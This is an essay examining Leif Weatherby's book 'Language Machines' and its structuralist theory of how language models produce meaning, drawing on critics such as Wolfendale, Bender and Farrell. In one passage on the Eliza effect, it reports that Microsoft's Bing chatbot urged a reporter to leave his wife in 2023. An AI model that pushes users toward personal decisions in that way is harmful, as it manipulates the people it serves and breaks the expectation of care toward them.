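# Leif Weatherby's "Language Machines": its argument and structure

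## The book and the views of AI it rejects

*Language Machines: Cultural AI and the End of Remainder Humanism* is a work of literary and linguistic theory about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its author, Leif Weatherby, argues that these models reproduce language and culture but not thought. He takes them as proof that language works first as a system of signs related to one another, and that its ability to refer to things in the world comes later and depends on that system. This view of language comes from structuralism, a tradition that began with the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913), and Weatherby thinks it explains the models better than cognitive science or statistics.

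University of Minnesota Press published the book on 24 June 2025. Weatherby is associate professor of German at New York University and founding director of its Digital Theory Lab, and his earlier work includes a book on German Romanticism. He dates his interest in language models to 2019. In a radio interview, Write On! Radio's *Leif Weatherby* (2025), he recalled a sample that OpenAI released with its model GPT-2. Given a prompt about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes, the model wrote a complete science news story about four-horned unicorns, with quotations from researchers. Weatherby was struck by its command of genre, since earlier programs had managed a few sentences or a paragraph at best.

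A language model learns by prediction. Engineers gather a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Weatherby put the number of tokens for leading models in 2025 at six to ten trillion. For each stretch of text, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program passes the error back through the network's layers, adjusts the numerical weights slightly and repeats. To generate text, the finished model draws one token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Companies then refine the model, partly with ratings from human workers, who number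 in the tens of thousands according to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). Conversations with users do not ordinarily change the weights.

The book has eight parts:

- **Introduction: AI between Cognition and Culture** attacks the idea that language rests on reference, and the habit of defining humans by what machines lack.
- **1. How the Humanities Lost Language: Syntax, Statistics, and Structure** compares three theories of language and blames literary scholars for abandoning its technical study.
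- **2. The Eliza Effect Goes Global: Intelligence as Simulacrum** goes back to the first mathematical models of neural networks and argues that the humanities lack the means to understand machines that produce language.
- **3. The Semiological Surround, or How Language Is the Medium of Computation** describes everyday digital life as an environment that runs on language.
- **4. Large Literary Machines** uses poetry to argue that language generates before it communicates or refers.
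- **5. Computational Meaning: For a General Poetics** matches the design of current models with a structuralist theory of signs.
- **6. Poetic Ideology: The Packaged Semantics of Generative Culture** treats the output of models as evidence of ideology.
- **Conclusion: Language as a Service, or the Return of Rhetoric** proposes a new training in rhetoric for a world in which text comes on demand.

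Weatherby regards chapter 5 as the book's culmination. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, calls the book "frankly difficult" and points out that it makes claims about language as such but illustrates them only with English and German.

### The ladder of reference

Weatherby first rejects a view he calls the ladder of reference, which holds that language begins by naming things ("a rock", "my mother") and that everything else it does, from grammar to poetry to propaganda, builds on naming. *Language Machines* instead describes language as "an internally structured web of signs", and in an interview with Robin Manley for the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog, Weatherby said that this system "precipitates the referential and other local functions of language". He does not deny that there is a world or that people talk about it, but he claims that the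 system of signs comes before reference.

Weatherby begins his history with the German logician Gottlob Frege, who separated an expression's *Sinn*, or sense, from its *Bedeutung*, usually translated as "reference". "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they have different senses, so someone can be surprised to learn that they are the same object. The logical positivists of interwar Vienna took up the distinction because they wanted a language clean enough for natural science. As REINCANTAMENTO's *Poetics is All You Need* retells Weatherby's account, they regarded sense as the "slag of historical languages", an obstacle to reference that should be cleared away. Rudolf Carnap brought this programme to the University of Chicago in the mid-1930s, and after the war it shaped American philosophy of language. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named a related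 worry in AI research the "symbol grounding problem": combining symbols that connect only with other symbols cannot by itself make them meaningful. Weatherby replies that it is not clear how language is grounded for humans either.

Weatherby uses language models as a counterexample to the view that meaning is built up from contact with things. If that view were right, a system that had never perceived anything should produce nonsense or, at best, fragments. Instead, language models produce fluent, usable prose. Many current models also take in images and sound, but earlier models were already fluent with text alone. Weatherby concludes that theorists should give up the primacy of reference.

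Models picked up grammar, genre and tone from text, which is strong evidence against one version of the ladder, the idea that a learner must first attach words to things. But a philosopher who puts reference first can accept this and reply that fluency was never the issue. They can say that the fluent text either lacks meaning, as Emily Bender holds, or has meaning because its words do refer.

The second answer is harder for Weatherby, and it comes from two of his colleagues at New York University, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Saul Kripke gives the example of Giuseppe Peano. Many people believe only one thing about Peano, that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic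 named after him, which is false because Richard Dedekind discovered them first. Nothing in these people's heads picks Peano out, but they still refer to him when they say "Peano", because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. A model's training text belongs to such chains too, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the "natural histories" of its strings may be enough to connect the model's words with the world.

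The argument claims only a possibility, and it fits names better than most other words. It also leaves open whether a model asserts anything when it generates a sentence. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reaches a similar conclusion by deriving a model's reference from the intentions of its designers, who built it to answer questions with true sentences. If either argument succeeds, a language model does have reference, which makes Weatherby's counter-example much weaker.

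Weatherby answers the objection only implicitly. REINCANTAMENTO, which raises it, looks for a reply in the book's later chapters, where Weatherby describes how relations among words generate text without any step that connects a word to its object. This account of the mechanism is sound for a model that learns from text, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't need to dispute it. They ask what the words refer to once the model has produced them, while Weatherby asks what produces them, so both can be right. But his account cannot establish that the system of signs would exist without reference, because the people who wrote the training text were mostly talking about things. "Snow" appears near "cold" in that text because snow is cold. To show that the system comes first in the strong sense, Weatherby would need a body of text that owed nothing to the world, which nobody has.

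The philosopher Peter Wolfendale thinks Weatherby's history goes wrong at Frege. His review, Deontologistics' *Computation and its Connotations*, is largely admiring, but he objects that Weatherby takes Frege's *Bedeutung* (reference) for meaning when *Sinn* (sense) is much closer to it. Weatherby relies on the fact that *Bedeutung* means "meaning" in everyday German, but Frege used it as a technical term. A person can understand "the morning star" by grasping its sense, without ever learning that it refers to Venus. For Frege a sentence refers to one of only two things, the true or the false, so if reference were meaning, all true sentences would mean the same. Wolfendale does not blame Weatherby entirely, because Frege also tied the sense of a sentence to the conditions under which it would be true, and analytic philosophy's habit of putting reference first comes from that.

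The correction matters beyond the translation because it brings back an option that Weatherby passes over. A follower of Frege can start from whole sentences and explain their meaning by the inferences they support. Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed this position, inferentialism, and Wolfendale shares it. Anyone who knows what "Tuesday" means can infer "it's Wednesday tomorrow" from "it's Tuesday today". A blind biologist who could never spot a tiger may know perfectly well what the word means, but not if she fails to understand that a tiger is an animal. Like structuralism, inferentialism locates meaning in relations inside language and doesn't treat reference as the foundation. But these relations are reasons for saying one thing given another, which Saussure's differences between signs are not. Rejecting the ladder therefore does not by itself establish structuralism.

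### Remainder humanism and the sceptics

Weatherby attributes many AI critics' insistence on reference or intention to remainder humanism, a habit of argument that he summed up for Manley as "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly". It defines the human as whatever the latest machine cannot do. In the book he calls the resulting boundary a "moving yet allegedly bright line". He objects that the line has to shift with each new system, and that guarding it keeps people from examining the language the machines produce. He brings the same charge against researchers who fear superintelligence. The sceptics are a more awkward target, since he shares their distrust of the industry's promises.

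Noam Chomsky's scepticism about language models rests on a theory of language that predates them. He argues that language is an innate capacity of the human mind that builds nested structures without limit, and that the sentences people utter are its outward products. Children acquire a language from modest evidence. Surveying text, however much of it, can show which sentences occur but cannot explain why grammar takes the form it does. He therefore regards a language model as "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", a phrase from a *New York Times* essay he co-wrote in 2023, and thinks its success has no bearing on the science of language.

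Weatherby replied to Manley that Chomsky and his followers end up "essentially saying that words aren't language". He added that the 2023 essay reuses examples from Chomsky's 1957 book *Syntactic Structures* without adjustment. That second remark rather undercuts the diagnosis that Chomsky keeps moving a line to stay ahead of the machines, since he has said the same thing since 1957, though he may be wrong. Weatherby also grants the factual point that matters most to Chomsky. He thinks it fairly certain that models do not produce language in anything like the way people do, since they need vastly more data. The two men disagree about whether "language" should refer to a capacity in the head or to the mass of signs that circulates outside it. The models are a good reason to want a science of those signs, but they give Chomsky no reason to stop studying the capacity.

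Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has a different objection, which concerns meaning. She set it out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written with Timnit Gebru, then a researcher at Google, and two others. Gebru lost her job over the paper, which also dealt at length with the environmental impact and financial cost of large models. The paper's famous claim is that a language model is a device for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, with no access to what the forms refer to and no intent to communicate. "Stochastic" means that the model chooses its words partly by chance, according to probabilities. When two people talk, each tries to work out what the other wants to get across. People do the same out of habit when they read machine text, and so supply a meaning that nobody put there.

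Weatherby sees this as a retreat. He thinks critics made the speaker's intent the essence of language because machines had begun to produce fluent text. He told Manley that the critics' phrase "synthetic text" makes no sense to him, because all text is synthetic and people have treated writing as the mark of artifice since Socrates. He also points out that neither teachers nor software can reliably tell machine prose from human prose, and that his own university switched off the plagiarism program Turnitin almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared. He takes this as evidence that "we have basically captured language along its most essential axis".

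The failure of detection does not show that much. A forged banknote that no cashier can spot is still a forgery, because whether a note is genuine depends on who issued it. In Bender's view, meaning likewise depends on the source of the text. The evidence does count against the word "haphazardly", since text that stays coherent over many pages is not haphazard, whatever else it may lack. REINCANTAMENTO welcomes the paper as a corrective to advertising but finds that its central claim has come to feel anachronistic.

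Another version of the argument from intent does not depend on what is in a speaker's mind. The Jester's *the third Yes*, a review essay on the book, bases it on responsibility. People who sign a sentence are bound by it, but a model's output binds nobody until someone forwards it, files it or publishes it as their own. Weatherby praised the essay in a comment underneath and discussed its reading of the philosopher Jacques Derrida, but he did not address this point.

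Weatherby may not want to contest this point. In his Programmable Mutter review, *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, the political scientist Henry Farrell reports that for Weatherby a model can write poetry, in the sense of language in new forms, but "only a person can write a poem", because a poem joins poetry to an intention. That looks much like a remainder, something only humans can do. Weatherby can fairly reply that he does not define language by this remainder, but his position is still closer to Bender's than his polemic suggests.

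Bender has not softened her position. Her 2026 entry for an Oxford encyclopedia, *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing label from the start. She classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines". She proposes that they model the distribution of word forms in text, and that the people who test them interpret the results as reasoning. She recalls ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, which answered "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase. ELIZA showed early on that a program can simulate conversation without representing what anyone means.

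Her explanation suits conversation better than programming. When a model writes code, the code passes or fails its tests, however generous the reader. Wolfendale takes a more useful test for parrots from Brandom. A bird that has learned to squawk "That's red!" at red things does not know what "red" means, because it cannot tell that a red thing is coloured and is not green. This test does not depend on intent. For a model, it concerns how reliably the model follows out the consequences of what it generates, which researchers can measure. Wolfendale guesses that ordinary language models confuse implication with mere association, and that "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps and often train on answers that a program can check, have begun to distinguish the two.

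### The quarrel over "cultural technology"

Weatherby also argues with people who agree with him about what the models are. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* in March 2025 that large models are not developing into agents. They class them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as a technology "allowing humans to take advantage of information other humans have accumulated". A market price compresses many facts about production into one number, which a buyer can use without knowing any of them. A language model similarly compresses text and also loses detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

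Weatherby told Write On! Radio that he and Gopnik's group "broadly agree". Both describe the models as machines for culture that make genres and conventions available for new uses, and both think that people who expect autonomous superintelligence are confused about what the models are.

In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, published in Programmable Mutter in August 2025, Farrell compares four positions without picking a winner. He calls his own Gopnikism. Interactionists, who build on the work of the anthropologist Dan Sperber, ask how human minds that evolved to detect agents everywhere will receive text with no agent behind it. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his co-authors treat a chatbot as role play, in which the model can continue as any of a great many characters from its training text but has no true self. The fourth position is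 structuralism, which Weatherby represents.

Gopnikists and structuralists disagree about what culture is good for. Gopnikists value culture because it stores what people have learned by acting on the world. Children experiment and discover new causal relations. Language models have only the record of such discoveries, so they can pass on and rearrange knowledge but are badly placed to add to it. This view keeps the ladder of reference and places the models too high on it to have direct contact with the world. Weatherby thinks the ladder is unnecessary. In a line that Farrell quotes, he complains that "cognitive approaches miss that the interesting thing about LLMs is their formal-semiotic properties", meaning how their signs relate to one another, regardless of whether the models are intelligent. The distance from the world that Gopnik considers a defect is what interests Weatherby about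 them.

Yet on the radio he said he really liked Gopnik's contrast between humans, who can create, and models, which can imitate. He added that models imitate something so vast that the results can shock. That contrast is hard to distinguish from the formula he gave Manley for remainder humanism.

One part of the Gopnikist position has also become dated. Farrell and colleagues allowed that artificial systems might some day find out truths for themselves, but they firmly distinguished language models from such systems. That distinction is now difficult to draw, because models write programs, run them, read the error messages and try again, so something other than human text corrects them. The change affects structuralism less, because Weatherby never treated contact with the world as the test of whether a model has language.

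Farrell and Shalizi have since moved the emphasis from culture to society. *AI as Social Technology*, their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, repeats that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a "category error". It builds on the idea of a coarse-graining, a simplified representation that keeps the main features of something complex and discards the rest. One example is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. A few standard grades let merchants buy wheat without inspecting it, but they also let the owners of grain elevators mix good wheat with bad until the blend just qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense. Farrell and Shalizi want to ask what a language model's simplification loses and who gains by it, as one would ask about the grades.

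Farrell and Shalizi also describe the model as a relation between people, namely its users and those who wrote its training text. Researchers with access to the model and the text can trace some outputs back to individual writers. Farrell and Shalizi differ most from Weatherby here, because they want to know who the thousands of applicants behind the cover letter were. Weatherby follows the structuralists in treating language as a system that no author owns, so he sees the letter as the product of a genre that none of those applicants invented.

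## Three theories of language, and why the book chooses structuralism

The idea that a genre can produce a letter no applicant invented depends on Saussure's structuralism, a theory that most linguists gave up decades ago. Weatherby spends his first chapter, "How the Humanities Lost Language", defending it against two rivals. Saussure found the order of language in the relations among signs, while Chomsky looks for it in the human mind and the statistical school looks for it in the record of what people have said and written.

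### Syntax and statistics

Chomsky's best-known argument against statistics uses two strings of words from *Syntactic Structures*: "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". English speakers accept the first as a sentence and reject the second. Meaning cannot explain the difference, because both are nonsense. Chomsky argued that frequency cannot explain it either. In 1957 he could safely assume that nobody had ever said these strings, so a count of past usage would give zero for both. He concluded that speakers must know rules that apply to sentences they have never met.

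The part about frequency turned out to be wrong, because a statistical model does not have to count whole sentences. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a small model on newspaper text. The model sorted words into classes, so it could estimate the probability of an unseen pair such as "green ideas" from similar pairs. It gave Chomsky's first string a probability about 200,000 times higher than that of the second. Weatherby discusses a related reply by Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, who points out that modern models are far richer than the simple word chains Chomsky attacked.

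Chomsky can still ask what a neural network's success with English explains about the language. Ancient astronomers described the planets as moving on epicycles, small circles carried round on larger ones. With enough circles they could match almost any path, so the match did not explain why planets move as they do. If a neural network is just as flexible, we can learn nothing about English from its success. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald are more optimistic in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). In 2024, they and their colleagues had trained small models on English and on scrambled versions of it that no human community could plausibly speak. The models learned real English more readily, which would not happen if they could fit everything equally well.

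The statistical view starts from what Weatherby and others call the distributional hypothesis. The University of Virginia's *What Large Language Models Know* credits its first scientific version to the American linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. Harris observed that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost all the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of them. He proposed measuring differences in meaning by these differences in surroundings. The British linguist J. R. Firth summarized the idea as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The statistical approach requires no theory of grammar or knowledge of what the words refer to.

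The approach has dominated language engineering since the late 1990s, and its success led to some contempt for theory. REINCANTAMENTO repeats a joke that Weatherby attributes to Robert Mercer of IBM, that the speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. (Most accounts credit Frederick Jelinek, who ran the same group.) Weatherby doesn't dispute the results, but he told Manley that the statistical view "amounts to optimization without enlightenment": it produces better and better models but doesn't explain what they have captured.

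### Saussure's system of differences

Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics*, which colleagues assembled from students' notes and published in 1916, divides a sign into two parts. The signifier is the sound pattern of "tree" as a speaker knows it, and the signified is the concept of a tree, not an actual tree. The bond between them is arbitrary, since *arbre* works just as well in French and *Baum* in German. It is still binding, because no single speaker can make "tree" mean "cat" for everyone else.

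Saussure explained value by comparing words with money. A five-franc coin can be exchanged for something unlike itself, such as bread, or compared with something like itself, such as a one-franc coin or a dollar. Its metal alone doesn't determine what it buys or how it compares with other money. Similarly, a word stands for a concept, but its value depends on the other words in the language. French *mouton* covers both the animal and its meat, while English "sheep" covers only the animal because English also has "mutton". The two words can therefore refer to the same animal and still differ in value.

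Weatherby calls this the differential hypothesis, and the word "boy" shows how it differs from the distributional one. A distributional researcher counts the words that occur near "boy" in a large collection of texts, perhaps "little", "school" and "mother", and then looks for other words with similar counts. For Saussure, "boy" gets its meaning from its differences from other words, such as "girl" in sex, "man" in age and "lad" in tone. If English lost "lad", "boy" would have to cover its meaning too, so the value of "boy" would change even if every existing sentence containing it stayed the same. Contrast also distinguishes "girl", the opposite of "boy", from "lad", a near-synonym. Simple counts blur this difference because "girl" and "lad" both occur near much the same words as "boy".

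The distributional and differential hypotheses are more closely related than their names suggest. Weatherby draws on the philosopher Juan Luis Gastaldi, who traces the distributional approach back through Harris to Saussure and the Danish structuralist Louis Hjelmslev. Gastaldi (2021) bases this argument, in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language*, on the mathematics of word counts. In a language model, the distributional hypothesis describes how the system learns, and the differential hypothesis describes what it has learned. Weatherby goes further and holds, with Saussure, that the whole system determines its parts. Training partly supports him, because words share the same numerical weights and an adjustment made for one can shift many others. But the weights start out random and the whole forms through millions of local corrections, so Saussure's view fits the finished model better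 than it fits the training process.

Saussure deliberately set history aside because he thought that the current state of a language contains far more information about what its words mean than their past does. Weatherby told Manley that this is "an almost exact match" for a trained model, which captures a recent state of written language. He suspects that models favour the present, and has seen errors that seem to come from internet memes.

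Many linguists doubt that a language is a system of this kind. Language Hat's post *modernizing linguistic typology* quotes the American linguist Charles Hockett, who decided late in his career that the search for an exact formal system behind a language was "a wild goose chase". A reader's comment on Farrell's Programmable Mutter review, which also appeared on the group blog Crooked Timber, gives another reason for structuralism's decline. The commenter, who studied at Bologna when the semiotician Umberto Eco taught there, recalls that Eco's early work illustrated the idea of a code with a device that measures the water level behind a dam and signals for the gates to open. Eco's later books are about the guesses readers make about what a writer means, because even simple sentences proved impossible to interpret without them. This is a serious objection for Weatherby, who wants to keep intent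 out of the theory. He can reply that language models resolve many such ambiguities from the surrounding text alone, which nobody in Eco's day could have shown.

### Kant, Hume and Marx

Weatherby gives each theory a philosophical ancestor. Chomsky's is Immanuel Kant. Kant asked what the mind must contribute for experience to be possible, and Chomsky asks the same about language. Weatherby finds that they also share a difficulty. Kant had to explain how abstract categories apply to what people see and hear, and Chomsky has to explain how abstract structures connect with particular words and their meanings. The ancestor of the statistical view is David Hume, who traced the idea of cause to the experience of one event regularly following another. Distributional linguists likewise rely on which words regularly occur together.

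Weatherby considers structuralism dialectical, meaning that it explains a system by the contradictions within it. He has in mind Marx's analysis of the commodity, which has both a use and an exchange value, the second only in relation to all other commodities. Weatherby thinks Saussure's sign has the same double character. Lévi-Strauss, the anthropologist who made structuralism famous, rejected Marxism, but Weatherby attributes this to French politics in the 1950s.

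In his Deontologistics review, Wolfendale calls the first of these labels dubious because he considers Chomsky a Cartesian. Chomsky presumably agrees, since he published a book called *Cartesian Linguistics* in 1966. René Descartes held that people are born with certain ideas. The claim that grammar is inborn is likewise a factual claim about human beings, so studies of how children learn could count against it. Kant's categories, by contrast, are supposed to be conditions of any experience, so no particular experience could refute them. Weatherby complains that Chomsky's approach "always fumbles the actual empirical stuff". If Chomsky is a Cartesian, that complaint needs evidence about children, not just a philosophical label. Wolfendale also objects to the dialectics, which he thinks amount to little more than "a handful of constitutive tensions".

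### How the humanities lost language

When Chomsky's followers pushed structuralism out of linguistics, it survived in the humanities, where scholars applied it to myths, fashion and novels. Jacques Derrida then attacked its foundations in *Of Grammatology* (1967). He focused on Saussure's remark that, historically, speech always comes first, and saw in it an old prejudice, phonocentrism, which holds that meaning is immediately present in the voice and that writing only records it afterward. He argued that speech depends on differences and absences just as much as writing does.

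Weatherby thinks Derrida made too much of the remark. On his reading, as The Jester explains it, Saussure meant only that the values of signs shift and settle as people use them. Derrida turned this into a thesis about the origin of meaning. In Georges Bataille's terms, he moved from a restricted economy, which is like a set of accounts for a closed system, to a general economy, which includes everything that escapes the accounts, such as waste and excess. Weatherby accepts Derrida's conclusion that no sign can serve as a gold standard for all the others. He faults the next generation of critics, who learned to discuss "writing" as a general condition and stopped studying how particular systems of signs work. As a result, they had little response when the psychologist Steven Pinker popularized Chomsky's picture of language in the 1990s, and even less to contribute when engineers began turning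 words into numbers.

Derrida himself has a decent defence. The Jester points to Derrida's essay on two words from James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, "HE WAR". They can be English, as in "he wars", or half German, since *war* means "was", and they also come close to *wahr*, "true". Derrida examines this particular sequence of letters in detail, asking how many words there are and in which languages. In a comment, Weatherby mostly agreed, though he still held Derrida partly responsible for what his successors abandoned.

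The historian Bernard Geoghegan gives a less flattering account of structuralism. His book *Code* (2023) traces its ties to cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication, and connects both with technocratic programmes for managing society. Farrell's Programmable Mutter review retells Geoghegan's story of the linguist Roman Jakobson, who arrived at a Harvard lecture room to find that the economist Wassily Leontief had left his diagram of inputs and outputs on the blackboard. Jakobson stopped his students from erasing it and lectured from it, because he thought linguistics and economics had exactly the same problem. Weatherby finds this confidence inspiring, while Geoghegan thinks it served the forces of Western capitalist production.

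When Manley put Geoghegan's view to him, Weatherby replied that *Language Machines* is "a theory book, pure and simple", and that he could not get from stories about the Cold War to the analysis he wanted. That is a fair defense of the theory, which can be true whoever funded it. But in his first chapter Weatherby also tells a history in which the humanities lost something through neglect. If later critics had political reasons to distrust a science of codes, some of them gave it up knowingly rather than through neglect.

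### Intelligence as a copy with no original

Chapter 2 addresses whether chatbots think, the question most readers bring to them. Weizenbaum's ELIZA ran a script that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was shocked when people credited it with intelligence. According to *Reading ELIZA*, an essay in *electronic book review*, the experience turned him into a critic of AI and something of a heretic in his department at MIT. The habit of attributing a mind to a program is now called the "Eliza effect".

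The effect bears on Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Language models now pass it, but critics answer that people are easy to fool, so a pass proves little. Goncalves (2025) counts this among six common criticisms that are unfair to Turing, and argues that Weizenbaum co-opted the test. Weatherby does not think the chatbots are intelligent, but as Farrell's Programmable Mutter review explains, he thinks the people they fool are not entirely wrong, because much of what passes for individual thought already happens in shared systems of signs. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife after he had asked it about its "shadow self", a term from Carl Jung. Many readers thought a disturbed mind was emerging, whereas Weatherby thinks the chatbot was reproducing the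 average way in which people write about obsessive love.

Weatherby finds support in the origins of neural networks. In a 1943 paper, Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, described an idealised neuron that fires if enough of its inputs are active and otherwise stays silent. With two inputs, a threshold of two makes the neuron compute "and", and a threshold of one makes it compute "or". An input that blocks firing supplies "not". Networks of these neurons can therefore compute any formula of elementary logic, whether they are made of cells or wires. Weatherby reads the paper as more philosophy than biology, an attempt to state what any knower would need, whether or not it has a brain. McCulloch later described a network that selects A over B, B over C and C over A, so no single value ranks highest.

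Weatherby takes from Turing the idea that an intelligent machine must be able to make mistakes. He connects it with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and concludes that computation has to go beyond its current rules. Wolfendale objects that Gödel's theorem is about what can be proved from axioms by fixed rules. Most programs are not proofs, and the theorem does not cover a network's search for a useful model of its data during training.

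Weatherby adds a term from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, the simulacrum, which is a copy that has no original. Baudrillard's example was Disneyland, whose obvious fakery helps people believe that the rest of America is real. Weatherby argues that intelligence is also a simulacrum, because it has always consisted of signs and performances, with no pure human substance underneath for machines to copy. On this view, the question of whether a machine really thinks has no answer, because there is no original to compare it with, and Weatherby can turn to the language itself.

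This convenient result comes too easily, because even if intelligence has no essence, people and models can still differ in how they learn, what they remember and which mistakes they make, and researchers can measure these differences. Weatherby relies on one of them when he says that models need far more data than people do. He also told Manley that language models have not captured intelligence and that he was not sure the idea was coherent. If the idea is incoherent, his claim that models have not captured intelligence would be meaningless.

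Weatherby has since made the case more plainly in *Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), written with Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht, which borrows from Stephen Jay Gould's attack on IQ. Psychologists noticed that scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, extracted a single factor from the correlations and then treated it as a thing in the head that caused the scores. Gould objected that the same method will extract a factor from any table of numbers, even one that combines oak trees with boat speeds. That is true, but the factor from a random table explains very little, while the one from mental tests explains a good deal. The argument shows that a summary is not automatically a cause, but it doesn't settle whether the factor from mental tests is one.

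### What an image classifier offers

Weatherby sets aside the question of thought and argues in chapter 3 that language is the medium of computation. Programmers name things in words, users give instructions in words, and people label the data from which networks learn. In the introduction he calls language "an always-present and usually necessary choke point" through which other kinds of meaning pass. Wolfendale grants much of this for ordinary software. The program behind a café's till, for example, may contain a category "product" that includes "beverage", which in turn includes "latte", all borrowed from everyday speech. In a neural network, by contrast, the labels may be words, but nobody wrote down the rule it follows from image to label, and that rule need not resemble anything in language.

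Weatherby's main example is a network that identifies squirrels in photographs. It trains on thousands of images that people have labeled, adjusting its weights until its own labels match theirs. Given a new photograph, it returns "squirrel" with a score. Weatherby classifies this kind of reasoning using a scheme from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose that photographs of squirrels show a certain pattern of pixels, P.

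| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Squirrel photographs show P. This is a squirrel photograph. | This photograph shows P. |
| Induction | These are squirrel photographs. They show P. | Squirrel photographs show P. |
| Abduction | Squirrel photographs show P. This photograph shows P. | This may be a squirrel photograph. |

Only the deduction is certain. The abduction is a guess, because a stuffed toy might show P too. Weatherby argues that a network's output "squirrel" is an abduction, whereas the usual account treats it as a finding, reached by learning a rule through induction and then applying it by deduction. The network receives only data that people have already sorted, never an actual squirrel, and its output is a possible judgment for someone to accept or refuse. He calls this the data hypothesis and extends it to the whole world of machine-classified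 data.

Wolfendale agrees that classifiers offer options for judgment but denies that they infer anything. As an inferentialist, he reserves the word "inference" for steps from one statement to another. Someone who looks up and says "There, a cat!" is responding to what is in front of them, not reasoning from a premise. Wolfendale gives the example of workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex very reliably but can't say how they do it. Other people can trust the sorting because of its track record. A classifier is like these workers, except that, like Brandom's parrot, it doesn't grasp what follows from its label. Abduction would also require a rule that runs from label to image, such as what a squirrel photograph should look like, but most classifiers have no such rule and go straight from image to label.

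The philosopher of biology John Wilkins reached a similar view through a different argument. In *pattern recognition neither deduction nor induction* he argues that naturalists who sort specimens before they have a theory are recognising patterns, much as neural networks do. But he counts pattern recognition as a third kind of inference, alongside deduction and induction, so he supports only half of Wolfendale's case.

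Wolfendale's description of the mechanism is better, and it is more useful in practice because it directs attention to how often a classifier is right and on what sort of images. Weatherby's warning against treating a label as a fact still holds after this correction, but it applies less well when a label takes effect before anyone can consider it as a hypothesis, as when a spam filter deletes a message.

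Weatherby argues that generated text differs from labels because a sentence from a language model is a sentence, whereas a network's function for "squirrel" is not the human concept of a squirrel. This step from images to words takes him from computation in general to language in general, so his choice of examples starts to matter. Kirschenbaum notes that Weatherby keeps to English and German and leaves out aphasia and other disorders of speech. Turkish can put into one word what English spreads over several, so a theory built on differences between words ought to include a definition of a word. Omitting aphasia is stranger, since Jakobson, one of Weatherby's main authorities, based part of his theory on patients who had lost the ability either to choose words or to combine them. Some of this evidence would even have helped Weatherby, because people with severe aphasia can sometimes do arithmetic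 even when they can barely understand a sentence, which suggests that language and thought are separable in humans too.

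## How a language model is said to make meaning

Even if language and thought can be separated, Weatherby has to explain how a network that learns from text alone can generate sentences that mean something. He does this in chapters 4 and 5, starting with Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs engineer who founded information theory in 1948.

### Redundancy and word vectors

After "Beware of the" on a gate, the next word is probably "dog", possibly "step" and almost certainly not "although". Shannon called this predictability redundancy. He measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible continuation. Redundancy is 1 − H/Hmax, where Hmax is the entropy if all continuations were equally likely. Suppose only four words could follow. If they are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits and the redundancy is zero. If "dog" has a probability of 0.7 and the others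 0.1 each, the entropy drops to about 1.36 bits and the redundancy rises to about 0.32. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly half redundant, which is why people can often restore a text with many letters missing.

By this measure a random string carries the most information, because no part of it helps predict the rest. Weatherby's response to this paradox, as Wolfendale explains it in his Deontologistics review, is that real communication is always partly predictable, and that the predictions involve meaning as well as grammar. Grammar makes a noun likely after "Beware of the", but "dogs" is more likely than "daisies" only because of what the words mean. A table of probable continuations therefore already contains some semantics.

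Shannon kept meaning out of his theory, and a commenter on Farrell's Programmable Mutter review thinks Shannon "should never be mentioned in discussions like this". The commenter is right about entropy, which would still be 1.36 bits if "step" had a probability of 0.7 and "dog" only 0.1. But a language model learns the probability of each word, and these probabilities distinguish a gate with a dog from a gate with a step, which is enough for Weatherby's argument.

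His next piece of evidence is word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013. It trains a small network to predict words from their neighbours, which gives each word a vector, or list of numbers. Relations between words become directions that one can add and subtract. Suppose the first number represents royalty and the second represents sex, so that "king" is (5, 2), "man" is (1, 2) and "woman" is (1, −2). Then king − man + woman gives (5, −2), and the nearest word should be "queen". Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and nobody labels them in this way.

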